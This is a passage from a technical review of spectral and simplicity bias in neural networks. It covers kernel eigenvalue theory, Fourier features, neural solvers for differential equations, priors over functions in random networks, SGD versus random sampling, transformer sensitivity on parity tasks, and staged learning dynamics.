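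Using the kernel of a two-layer network, they applied the theory to two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar in the two tasks, but the cumulative power C(ρ) rose faster for 0s and 1s, and the error on that task fell faster. Under another kernel, MNIST and CIFAR-10 also had similar eigenvalues but very different cumulative power. The inputs differ in these comparisons, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but the predicted error curves agreed closely with the measured ones.

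For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, learning the harmonics of degree l takes on the order of D^l examples. In 25 dimensions, that is about 25 examples for the linear part of the target, 625 for degree 2 and 15,600 for degree 3. Until there are enough examples to learn the higher degrees, those parts of the target act like label noise and make the lower degrees harder to learn. A component with an eigenvalue of zero, such as an odd frequency in a network without bias terms, acts as noise no matter how many examples there are.

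Noise of either kind can make additional data harmful. In the simplest case that Canatar and colleagues solve, N eigenfunctions share one eigenvalue and all others have none. Let α = P/N be the number of examples per eigenfunction, σ² the variance of the noise, and 1 the power of the target. For α below 1, the expected error of a method that fits every label exactly is

(1 − α) + σ² α / (1 − α)

With σ² = 0.1, the error is 0.6 at α = 0.5 and 1.0 at α = 0.9, where the model does no better than predicting zero everywhere. Beyond α = 1 there are more examples than adjustable coefficients, so the noise averages out. The error falls to 0.1 at α = 2. A penalty on complex functions removes the peak in error if its strength matches the noise, but too strong a penalty slows learning.

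These formulas only partly describe real networks. In a test with 50,000 hidden units and 25-dimensional inputs, trained networks followed the theory up to a certain number of examples and then deviated from it because their width was finite. The theory also assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A shortcut feature can therefore improve alignment as much as a core feature does, and the two can't be told apart from the calculated error.

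### Smooth within classes, sharp between them

If alignment matters most, the smoothest function that fits the data isn't necessarily the best one. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined this in image classifiers. They blended one test image into another in 50 to 100 small steps, recorded the class probabilities at each step, and calculated how much of the variation in those probabilities was at high frequencies. They did this for pairs of images from the same class and from different classes.

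Across six network designs on CIFAR-10, the more accurate networks had higher frequencies along paths between classes and lower frequencies along paths within a class. Raising accuracy by training longer, adding training images or using augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images, also widened this gap. With Mixup, a form of augmentation that blends pairs of training images, weak blending tended to widen the gap, while strong blending reduced both the gap and the accuracy. During training, frequencies rose along the paths between classes but fell along the paths within them. Spectral bias in these classifiers is therefore not a steady increase in the frequency of the whole function, as it is often summarized.

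One of the interventions is self-distillation. A "teacher" network trains under strong constraints (early stopping and a penalty on large weights), and a "student" of the same design then learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student was more accurate than its teacher and had a wider gap. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that the teacher acts like the filter engineers apply to a signal before sampling it, which removes detail too fine for the samples to capture.

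Results were less uniform across ten networks trained on ImageNet. Frequencies between classes rose during training, but frequencies within classes fell in some designs and rose more slowly in others. ImageNet classes are more varied than CIFAR-10 classes. ResNet50, a standard network, had higher frequencies within the more varied classes, perhaps because a class of very different-looking pictures needs a more complex function.

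These results are correlational, and some of them may just reflect accuracy, because a confident and correct classifier gives nearly constant outputs across blends of two cat pictures and switches abruptly across blends of a cat and a truck. The blended pictures also don't look like photographs, so the networks may behave differently on natural images. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a lower frequency everywhere makes a better classifier.

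### Images as functions of coordinates

Classifiers need high frequencies mainly near the boundaries between classes, but some networks need them across the whole input space. In computer graphics, for example, a network can store a single picture as a function that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The input has only two dimensions, so any fine detail in the picture becomes a high frequency in the function. An ordinary ReLU network trained this way produces a blurred copy.

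Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, measured the blur and found a way to reduce it. They trained four-layer networks on a quarter of the pixels of an image and tested them on the rest. On natural photographs the score was 19.32 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 11% of the full brightness range. They then replaced the coordinates v with a list of waves,

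γ(v) = [cos(2πb_1·v), sin(2πb_1·v), …, cos(2πb_m·v), sin(2πb_m·v)]

with 256 randomly drawn frequencies b_j. The score rose to 25.57 decibels, an error of about 5%. The method also helped when the network never saw the values it had to produce, and had to infer them from medical scans or from photographs of a scene. Ten more decibels on this scale mean a tenth of the squared error:

| Task | Plain coordinates (dB) | Fourier features (dB) | Reduction in squared error |
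|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 19.32 | 25.57 | 4-fold |
| Images of text | 18.40 | 30.47 | 16-fold |
| X-ray tomography, artificial test images | 16.75 | 28.33 | 14-fold |
| X-ray tomography, brain images | 15.44 | 19.88 | 3-fold |
| Magnetic resonance, brain images | 26.14 | 34.51 | 7-fold |
| Three-dimensional scenes from photographs | 22.41 | 25.48 | 2-fold |

The input waves work by changing the kernel. For two pixels v and v′, the product γ(v)·γ(v′) is the sum of cos(2πb_j·(v − v′)) over all the frequencies. The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network depends only on this product, and so only on the displacement between the pixels. If the frequencies are high, the cosines get out of phase after a short distance and the kernel drops off quickly, so correcting one pixel affects only its close neighbours. When the kernel is narrower than a fast wave's period, the wave's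 peaks and troughs cancel much less, which makes its eigenvalue larger.

Making high frequencies easier to learn weakens the protection against overfitting. Tancik and colleagues trained networks on 32 points of a random one-dimensional signal and gave the input wave of frequency j an amplitude of 1/j^p. Lowering p gave high frequencies more weight and steadily reduced the training loss. The test loss was lowest at p = 1 and rose at smaller values, because the networks fit the training points but oscillated wrongly between them. The frequencies therefore have to suit the task. In the image experiments, only their overall scale mattered much, and Tancik and colleagues chose it separately for each task using held-out signals. Training the frequencies along with the weights did not replace this search, because the frequencies barely moved from their starting values.

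Activation functions such as the Hat units of Hong and colleagues can even out the eigenvalues in a similar way. But when the eigenvalues are equal, r_i is the same for every pattern, so early stopping can no longer separate a slowly varying signal from rapidly varying noise. This could matter a good deal for a noisy measurement, though it matters little for a clean photograph.

### Differential equations

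Spectral bias causes similar trouble when networks solve differential equations, since many physical systems, such as turbulent flow and light waves, combine slow and fast variation. A physics-informed neural network is trained to output the unknown solution. Its loss is the squared amount by which that output violates the equation at randomly chosen points, plus a penalty for violating the boundary conditions.

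The review *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* compares such networks with multigrid methods, which are among the best conventional solvers. Multigrid methods build on simple iterative solvers, which are slow only on low-frequency errors. They move those errors to coarser grids, where the errors count as high-frequency, and so reduce errors at all frequencies at about the same rate. Neural solvers are not yet as efficient or reliable as multigrid methods.

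According to the review, the problem in a network with one hidden layer of tanh units comes from the size of the weights. If a unit's input weight is w, an error at frequency k contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to exp(−πk/(2|w|)). For w = 1, this factor is 0.21 at frequency 1 and 0.0004 at frequency 5. For w = 5, it is 0.21 at frequency 5. Larger starting weights or a stretched input coordinate therefore help the network learn high frequencies faster, but they also make it easier to fit noise, for the same reason that Fourier features do.

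The equation being solved can also affect how fast a network learns each frequency. Differentiating sin(kx) twice multiplies it by −k², so in a squared loss built on second derivatives, an error at frequency 10 counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error at frequency 1. This can speed up the learning of high frequencies, but high derivatives can also make training unstable. The Deep Ritz method instead minimizes an energy that contains only first derivatives, which makes training more stable but high frequencies slower to converge. According to the review, networks generally still learn low frequencies first with either loss, and nobody has compared the two systematically.

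Combining such a loss with a design that has little spectral bias can make a network learn high frequencies before low ones. Dolean (2026), in *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, multiplied each ReLU unit by a hat-shaped weight that is zero outside a short interval. In ordinary regression, the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates fell from 190,000 to 4.5 for a model of the same size. With the energy loss for the Poisson equation, the ratio still grew as the square of the number of units, but the low frequencies were now the slow ones. When the units respond almost equally to all frequencies, the derivatives in the loss make the high ones faster to learn. Wang and Gu's arithmetic implied that such a reversal was possible, and Dolean gives a practical case.

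Dolean's preconditioner, a matrix that rescales each training step so that all patterns shrink at similar rates, can correct the reversal. It requires extra computation tailored to the loss. The analysis covers one-dimensional problems and models that train only their output weights, but the improvement in regression persisted when the hidden weights were trained too.

Errors in scientific computing can also have causes unrelated to frequency. In *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, Heinlein and Taraz (2026) studied DeepONets trained to predict a physical system's later state from its starting state. One part of a DeepONet (the trunk) supplies a set of basic shapes, and another (the branch) calculates how much of each shape to add. With 50 or more shapes, nearly all the error came from the branch. To locate it, they fixed the shapes to the main patterns of variation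 in the training solutions. The total branch error is then the sum of σ_i² L_i over the shapes, where L_i is the error in the amount of shape i, and σ_i, its singular value, measures how prominent the shape is in the data.

Frequency here means how rapidly the correct amount of a shape changes as the starting state changes. In artificial data with nearly equal singular values, the network learned the low-frequency amounts better, as spectral bias predicts. When the high-frequency amounts belonged to shapes with much larger singular values, the network learned them too, because the squared singular value, σ_i², multiplies each shape's contribution to the gradient.

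Results on actual equations were mixed. For the Korteweg–de Vries and Burgers equations, which describe waves and shocks, shapes with higher estimated frequencies had larger errors. For the advection–diffusion equation, which describes how a substance drifts and spreads, the estimated frequencies hardly varied between shapes. The test error was about the same for all shapes and well above the training error, so the network was overfitting on all of them, which spectral bias does not explain. Heinlein and Taraz suggest that this problem had too few independent shapes to force the network to learn a general rule, but they have not tested this. Their frequency estimates are also rough, because no reliable method exists for scattered points in many dimensions.

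They also tried giving the less prominent shapes more weight in the loss. With equal weights, plain gradient descent fitted even the least prominent shapes on the training data, but its test errors on these were hardly better than if it had left them out. Weights proportional to σ_i, halfway between equal weights and the usual σ_i², gave the lowest test error. With the Adam optimizer, the usual loss worked best.

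### Time series and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) at first seemed to avoid spectral bias by design. An ordinary network applies a fixed activation function at each unit, while a KAN applies an adjustable function of one variable on each connection and adds the results. It builds these functions from splines, short polynomial pieces that are each nonzero only on a small interval, much like Hat units. For a single layer with d independent inputs, the ratio of the largest to the smallest relevant eigenvalue is at most a constant times d, however fine the pieces. For ReLU units, this ratio grows with the number of units.

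In forecasting, the inputs are not independent, because they are successive values of the same series. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (Zeng, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that the ratio then depends on the matrix R of correlations between those values. Under the approximation that the splines have the same correlations as the raw inputs, the ratio is at least half of λ_max(R)/λ_min(R). For three successive values, where neighbouring values have correlation ρ and the first and third have correlation ρ², λ_max(R)/λ_min(R) is 1.3 at ρ = 0.1 and 17 at ρ = 0.8. The smallest eigenvalue corresponds to a zigzag, in which the middle value moves in the opposite direction to its two neighbours. This pattern hardly varies in a smooth series, so the network gets little information from which to learn its effect.

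In experiments on artificial series, KANs learned the slow component of the target quickly at every level of correlation. Their errors on the faster components grew as the correlation increased, and with 15 inputs the networks barely learned these components. Part of this growth comes from the test design, because Zeng and colleagues defined the fast components as waves in the zigzag pattern, rescaled to have the same variance in every series. In the three-input case, raising the correlation ρ from 0.1 to 0.8 therefore makes the target about 2.4 times as steep in the original inputs. This is still a form of spectral bias, but it arises from the target as well as the network.

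To remedy this, Zeng and colleagues transformed the inputs before training. They applied a discrete cosine transform, which turns successive values into a set of nearly uncorrelated wave strengths, and then rescaled each strength to the same variance. In the three-input case, the test error fell about tenfold and no longer depended much on ρ. However, these series contained very little noise. Rescaling amplifies the zigzag pattern, which in a real record may be mostly measurement error.

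A comparison on real data suggests this concern is justified. *FreIE* (Sun, Ling and colleagues, 2025) measured how well ten forecasting models reproduced slow and fast variation in ETTh2, a standard dataset of electricity transformer readings. TimesNet had by far the smallest error in the upper half of the frequency range, 0.048, compared with 1.075 for FITS. But FITS made better forecasts overall, with a mean squared error of 0.272 compared with 0.320 for TimesNet. Sun and colleagues conclude that TimesNet overfitted the high frequencies and neglected the others.

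They describe the larger high-frequency errors of most models as spectral bias, but they measured the frequencies of the forecast series over time, not of the function from inputs to outputs. One of the models, DLinear, computes a linear function, which has no rapid variation, but its forecasts can still contain fast waves. Large high-frequency errors after training may also mean only that the fast variation is unpredictable. In such cases, remedies designed for spectral bias may not work. When Sun and colleagues replaced a recurrent network's activation function with a wavelet that reduces spectral bias in two-layer networks, the change helped on some artificial signals, but its effect became negligible when the strengths of the waves in the signals were changed slightly.

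## What networks compute before training

Spectral bias concerns the order in which training fits a target, but a bias toward simple functions exists before training starts. In most common designs, a network with random weights computes a far simpler function than one chosen at random from all possible functions. Researchers disagree about how much of a trained network's simplicity comes from this initial bias and how much comes from gradient descent.

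### A hundred million random networks

The basic experiment is to draw a network's weights at random many times and record its answers to every possible input. The share of draws that produce a function f is an estimate of P(f), the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f. This is the prior over functions. (In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability that one assigns before seeing any data.)

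Functions of seven bits suit the experiment because each one is a list of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2^128 such lists, or about 3 × 10^38. If random weights were equally likely to give any function, a hundred million draws would almost certainly all give different ones.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, the journal version of their seven-bit study, drew 10^8 sets of weights for a network with ten layers of 40 units. Some functions came up again and again, and their lists of answers compressed well. As the compressed length K(f) grew, P(f) fell roughly exponentially, in line with a bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues had proposed earlier:

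P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b do not depend on f, so every extra bit of complexity lowers the maximum probability by the same factor.

In ReLU networks, the bias towards simple functions hardly changes with the size of the random weights, so earlier researchers could not weaken it to see whether generalization suffered. Mingard and colleagues used tanh units, which let them weaken the bias. The output of a tanh unit follows its input almost linearly when the input is small, and levels off near −1 or 1 when the input is large in either direction. If the random weights are large, most units sit near one extreme or the other, a small change in the network's input flips some of them, and the flips multiply from layer to layer. As the standard deviation of the weights, σ_w, rose from 1 to 8, the bias weakened.

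They then trained networks at both settings on half of the 128 inputs. On simple targets, the networks that started with σ_w = 8 made many more errors on the other half than those that started with σ_w = 1. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. Across 1,000 runs on one target, the function that the σ_w = 1 networks found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually found a function more complex than the target.

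### Why a strong bias can still be too weak

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Yet a network at this setting nearly always computes a complex function, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2^K.

Suppose that each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK). The total probability of all functions with complexity K is then proportional to

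2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

If α = 1, the two effects cancel and a random network's function is equally likely to have any level of complexity. Weakening the bias slightly, to α = 0.9, makes functions with 100 more bits of complexity collectively about 1,000 times as likely, and at α = 0.5 they are about 10^15 times as likely. In the experiment, the distribution over complexity was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and tilted heavily towards complex functions at σ_w = 8.

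A rough calculation shows why the flat case is good for learning. Suppose the target has a complexity of 30 bits and α = 1. If about 128 levels of complexity share the total probability equally, the target's share is about 2^(−30)/128, or 2^(−37). A function unrelated to the target fits 64 training labels by luck with probability 2^(−64), so the unrelated functions that fit have a total probability of at most about 2^(−64). The target is 2^27 times as probable as all of them combined, a factor of more than a hundred million. The main alternatives to the target are functions that differ from it on a few inputs, so they make few mistakes. For a target with a complexity of 100 bits, the unrelated functions that fit by luck are together more probable than the target, which agrees with the poor results on complex targets.

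Mingard and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on a tenth of inputs, it has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. By Bayes' rule, a function's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times this chance of fitting. There are too many functions to calculate this for each one, so they grouped functions by complexity. For each level, they multiplied the measured prior by the average chance of fitting among the five most accurate functions they had found at that level.

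The prediction used no information from the training runs, but it matched the main trends in what SGD found for three targets, several training-set sizes and both values of σ_w. Averaging over one function or 50 instead of five changed little. The prediction gives only the likely complexity of the learned function, not which function the network learns, and it describes networks when they first fit all the training labels.

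They also tested learners that discard every function above a complexity limit. Once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, raising it further steadily increased the errors of a learner that picked at random among functions that fit the training data. Raising the limit made little difference to the σ_w = 1 network, which could represent the extra functions but rarely found them because its prior gives them little weight.

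Image classifiers have too many possible functions to list, so the evidence for them is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Larger σ_w and more layers both increased the test error. Larger σ_w also gave more complex functions before training, as measured by the share of images close to a decision boundary. When they replaced a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, the advantage of the more simplicity-biased networks shrank. But σ_w sets the size of the starting weights as well as the prior, and larger starting weights change how gradient descent proceeds, so these results do not separate the effect of the prior from the effect on training.

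### The components responsible

The contrast between ReLU and tanh suggests that the bias belongs to particular designs and not to neural networks in general. *Neural Redshift* tests this by varying one component at a time in random networks with two inputs. The output of such a network is effectively a greyscale picture, in which smooth shading means a simple function and fine grain a complex one. Frequency, polynomial degree and compressed length gave closely matching results:

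| Component | Complexity of the random function | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | low at every depth and weight size tested | larger weights mostly just enlarge the output |
| tanh, Gaussian or sine activation | rises steeply with depth and weight size | larger weights make each unit's response sharper or more wavy |
| Layer normalization | no longer depends on weight size | it rescales the signals before each activation |
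| Residual connections | near the lowest level at any depth | the input can bypass the nonlinear steps |
| Multiplying two signals together | higher | a product of two waves contains a faster wave |
| Width | unchanged | the contributions of many units average out |

ReLU behaves differently because max(0, cu) = c · max(0, u) for any positive number c, so if the bias terms are small, multiplying a layer's weights by c multiplies the output by c without changing its shape. The other activation functions lack this property. Close relatives of ReLU such as GELU, which many language models use, have it approximately, and the complexity of networks that use them rises slightly with depth and weight size.

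As a control, *Neural Redshift* includes a network with no bias towards any frequency. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and its weights set only the amplitude and phase of each wave. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the trained network is practically useless on new inputs.

The complexity of a random network also helped predict what the same architecture learned in training. In one task, each input was a list of integers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks fitted the training data in every version but generalized only with a divisor of 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions when the input to each activation was multiplied by a suitable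 constant. The best constant was larger for targets that alternated faster. Some activation functions failed with every constant, so matching the target's complexity does not guarantee generalization.

A second task connects the prior with shortcut features. Each picture combined a handwritten digit with a band of colour, and in the training data both indicated the correct number. Networks with a small constant, which compute simple functions before training, relied mostly on the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate constant and fell beyond it. Because the training data stayed the same while the prior changed, this is some of the better evidence that the functions networks compute before training are linked to the features they rely on afterwards. However, the constant also alters the course of training, and a band of uniform colour is a much easier shortcut than most.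 Later work learned an activation function for each task.

The function a network computes before training does not seem to determine what it learns. When a network with a design biased towards simplicity started from weights that computed a complex function, gradient descent did not end with a complex one. The design appears to shape both what random weights compute and what the network learns.

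### Architecture or gradient descent?

If most weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, an optimizer might find one without being biased toward simple functions itself. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea by fitting networks with two methods that don't use gradients. "Guess-and-check" draws random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly, while pattern search adjusts the weights. With small training sets, both methods reached test accuracies comparable to those of SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalization does not depend strongly on the choice of optimizer.

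Guess-and-check is practical only for tiny problems. A function with random outputs fits 16 binary labels once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 labels once in about four billion. All direct comparisons with SGD therefore use very few examples, far from normal training conditions.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the result depended on the starting weights. With each method, they fitted 2,000 small convolutional networks to 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy did not change, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network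 doesn't affect which class gets the higher score.

Large starting weights hamper SGD because they produce large outputs. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is already close to zero, so the gradient is tiny and the weights hardly move. The decision boundary can then stay very close to some of those images. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps pushing the boundary away from them.

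Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar losses, after dividing the outputs by a measure of weight size. Peleg and Hein argue that this comparison fails when SGD trains properly, because the two methods then reach very different losses. It is also unreliable across networks of different widths. Dividing by the original measure makes wider random networks seem to generalize better at a given loss, but dividing by the steepest slope of the output at any of the images makes them seem to generalize worse. Their average accuracy, which needs no such correction, stayed about the same across widths.

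Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already classified all the training images correctly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. SGD therefore does more than find a typical network among those that fit the training data.

The results for network size were more mixed. Wider networks generalized better with SGD but not with guess-and-check, and their random weights were no more likely to fit the training data. The benefit of width in these tests therefore came from SGD. Deeper networks generalized worse with guess-and-check and the same or worse with SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They add that deeper networks can do well with enough data.

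They also found that random deep networks fitted the training labels less often, and interpreted this as a sign that the networks compute more complex functions. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with *Neural Redshift*, where random ReLU networks stayed simple at every depth. Another possible explanation is that many of the deep networks gave nearly the same answer to every image, which is very simple behavior but can't fit two classes.

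These results do not rule out an important role for architecture. In the 16-image task, random networks that fit the data were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though no optimizer had steered them towards simplicity. SGD with good starting weights cut the error from 17.2% to 3.7%. Mingard and colleagues similarly attribute the fact that large networks generalize at all mainly to the prior, and allow that SGD and other choices improve on this. They cite earlier evidence that SGD finds each function about as often as random sampling would, though Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this evidence requires infinitely wide networks.

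Part of the disagreement may come from when each group measured its networks. Mingard and colleagues recorded the function when training first reached zero errors, while Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data. The decision boundary moves away from the examples mostly after the network first fits them. But timing doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because SGD networks in Peleg and Hein's experiment were more accurate than random ones at a similar loss even after a single pass.

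The control network in *Neural Redshift* has no prior in favour of low frequencies, and it failed to generalize with either gradient descent or guess-and-check. The success of random sampling therefore depends on how an architecture maps weights to functions, and does not follow from low training loss alone.

### A reason to expect simple functions from random weights

A counting argument explains part of the bias in ReLU networks. Suppose a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, computes the target exactly. A larger network of width W and depth D can compute the same function with w units in each layer, as long as the weights into those units from all the others are close to zero. The other units can do anything. This constrains roughly wWD weights out of about W²D. With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, about 100,000 weights must lie close to set values and nearly ten million are free.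 Functions that a smaller network can compute therefore take up more of the space of weights.

Gon Buzaglo and co-workers used this argument in 2024 for weights that can take only certain separate values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended it to continuous weights, where every weight may vary a little and the small network's function must survive the change. They consider a network drawn uniformly from all those that fit n noise-free examples to within a set tolerance. With high probability, the fraction of new inputs on which its error exceeds the tolerance is at most of the order

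wdWD / n

if one leaves out logarithmic factors and constants. The reasoning resembles the calculation for seven bits. Networks that are often wrong become rarer with every example, until the networks that contain the small solution outnumber them.

The result holds for the smallest network that explains the data, even though the sampling procedure is not given that network's size. However, the bound is useful only for very large datasets. In the example above, with d = 3, it is on the order of 300,000/n, so it cannot explain why guess-and-check succeeds with 16 images. The bound also rises with the width W, so it does not explain why SGD benefits from wider networks.

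Madhow and Wang prove a similar bound for data with m corrupted labels, which the network must also fit. The corrupted labels add a term on the order of Wmd/n. At a width of 1,000, this term exceeds 1 even if only 1% of the labels are wrong, and a bound above 1 is uninformative.

### Transformers and sensitive functions

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, process a sequence with attention, which gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions. *Neural Redshift* tests whether they share the bias by generating sequences with 1,000 copies of GPT-2, an early language model, with random weights. Each copy started from one symbol and added 100 more, always choosing the most probable next one. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the standard GELU activation with tanh or sine made them more complex, and ReLU made them simpler,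 much as in ordinary networks.

For trained transformers, most of the evidence concerns sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer. Its average over all inputs is

I(f) = Σ_i Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)]

The average sensitivity of a Boolean function f, written I(f), is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. It is 0 for a constant function, 1.875 for the majority vote of five bits, and k for the parity of k bits. If each bit of a uniformly random input flips with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p · I(f), so low sensitivity protects against noise.

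Satwik Bhattamishra and co-workers found that transformers learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, older networks that read a sequence one element at a time and update an internal memory. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes later theoretical and experimental support from Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, and from Bhavya Vasudeva and co-workers.

Parity is difficult for any network that learns by small corrections. A network that has identified all but one of the relevant bits still predicts no better than chance, so the loss barely reflects its progress. There are also 12,870 possible sets of relevant bits if half of 16 bits matter, and 705,432 if half of 22 do. Attention adds another difficulty. When it spreads evenly over n positions, flipping one relevant bit changes the average by only about 1/n but reverses the parity, so later layers need large, precisely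 adjusted weights to amplify the difference.

### When low sensitivity helps against noise, and when it misleads

Peters and colleagues asked whether transformers can learn a function from corrupted inputs. They drew random strings of bits, computed the correct label for each, and then flipped each input bit with probability p. They trained networks on these noisy inputs and tested them on clean ones. They trained each kind of network 300 times, with varied settings and starting weights.

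Transformers did well at predicting the majority vote of three or five bits hidden among 20 to 50. With only 2,000 training examples and modest noise, the median transformer beat the best LSTM and came close to the best possible accuracy. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did, although most attempts with either architecture failed.

For parity and for a majority vote of an odd number of bits, though not for every function, the best way to predict the label from noisy input is to apply the function itself. For example, with four relevant bits and p = 0.1, applying parity to the noisy bits gives the right label 70.5% of the time, and no other rule does better. A network that minimizes its error on noisy data therefore also moves toward the true function.

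For many functions, the best rule for predicting the output from noisy input is simpler than the function itself. Consider a function that returns 1 only if two bits are both 1. At p = 0.3, a noisy input of 11 probably came from a different string, so the best prediction is always 0. This constant rule is wrong on 25% of noisy inputs, compared with 25.5% for the true function. On clean inputs, the true function is always right, but the constant rule is wrong whenever both bits are 1.

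The best rule for predicting a function's output from noisy input is often less sensitive than the function itself. Random functions of n bits, for large n, have an average sensitivity of n/2. Using a formula they derived, Peters and colleagues found that the best rule's average sensitivity is about 0.43n when each bit is flipped with probability 0.1, and 0.24n when that probability is 0.3. They also trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but usually failed on clean ones, succeeding only when the true function and the best noisy rule were nearly the same.

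Any learner that minimizes the noisy loss well would end up with the same wrong rule, so most of these failures can be explained without simplicity bias. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this confound and removed it with a "trap", a function whose accuracy on noisy inputs was almost equal to that of a much less sensitive rule, so that the loss hardly favoured either. The transformers converged on the less sensitive rule. LSTMs also failed, but by memorizing the training data. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers learned the true function, but only if the term had the right strength. This is direct evidence that the bias can determine which rule is learned when two fit about equally well. The effect may seldom matter in natural data, since it requires fairly high noise rates and the experiments used independent flips of uniformly random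 bits.

Paren compared a small GPT-style transformer with a fully connected network on parities in which half of the d input bits matter. Both could learn them. With 8,000 training examples, each mastered the parity for d = 16, although they had seen only about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. The fully connected network improved with more data and reached d = 22 with ten times as many examples. The transformer got worse when the number of training steps stayed the same. Its accuracies for d = 18 were:

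| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | Steps in proportion to data: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorized its data. With 80,000 examples, it could not fit them in the time allowed, but it learned the parity perfectly when given ten times as many steps. The transformer can therefore represent the function, and it failed at first because optimization was slow. Paren suggests that more varied data may weaken the signal attention uses to locate the relevant bits, but has not tested this.

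Paren also added noise by giving some examples labels that disagreed with the parity. This noise reduced accuracy less in transformers than in fully connected networks, which often memorized the wrong labels, but it hurt the transformers more as the parity grew larger. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because at the same width setting the transformer had about 35 times as many weights, and Paren trained it with two standard safeguards against memorization that the fully connected network did not have.

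In a last set of experiments, the data contained five small parities that each agreed with the label 60% of the time and one larger parity that always did. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in most settings they failed to use the reliable parity once it had ten or more bits. Unlimited fresh examples, which make memorization impossible, improved the fully connected network's results in every setting. The transformer often did worse with fresh examples than with the fixed 8,000, even after 100,000 training steps.

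## Learning in stages, and what the optimizer changes

The calculation behind spectral bias assumes that the neural tangent kernel stays fixed during training. In a network that starts from small weights, the kernel changes substantially, and training tends to happen in stages. The network learns one part of the target, makes almost no progress for a while, and then learns another part. These stages depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent produces them, but the popular optimizers Adam and Muon weaken or remove them.

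### One component at a time

A network with two layers and no activation function computes a linear map, but it does not learn like a single layer. In the smallest case, the first layer multiplies the input x by u, the second multiplies the result by v, and the correct output is sx. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is ½(s − uv)², and gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

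du/dt = v(s − uv), dv/dt = u(s − uv)

Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight as a factor, so two small weights both change slowly. If they start out equal they remain equal, and their product σ = uv follows

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The solution is an S-shaped curve:

σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ_0 − 1) exp(−2st))

At first σ grows exponentially at the rate 2s from its tiny starting value σ_0, then levels off at s. It reaches 95% of s after about ln(19s/σ_0)/(2s), which is proportional to 1/s apart from the logarithm.

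With many inputs and outputs, learning follows several such curves at once. The data affect training through a matrix of the average products of outputs and inputs. This matrix is a sum of components, each linking one direction among the inputs to one direction among the outputs with a strength s. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives the derivation, which goes back to work by Andrew Saxe and co-workers in 2014. The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the starting weights already line up with the components. The second assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because small random weights line up with the components early in training.

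Suppose two components have strengths 10 and 1, and both start at σ_0 = 0.0001. The stronger one reaches 95% of its strength at t = 0.72, when the weaker one has reached only 0.04%. The weaker one reaches 95% at t = 6.1, which is 8.4 times as long, and this ratio approaches 10 as the starting weights shrink. In the meantime, the network computes a simpler map than its target, with one component instead of two.

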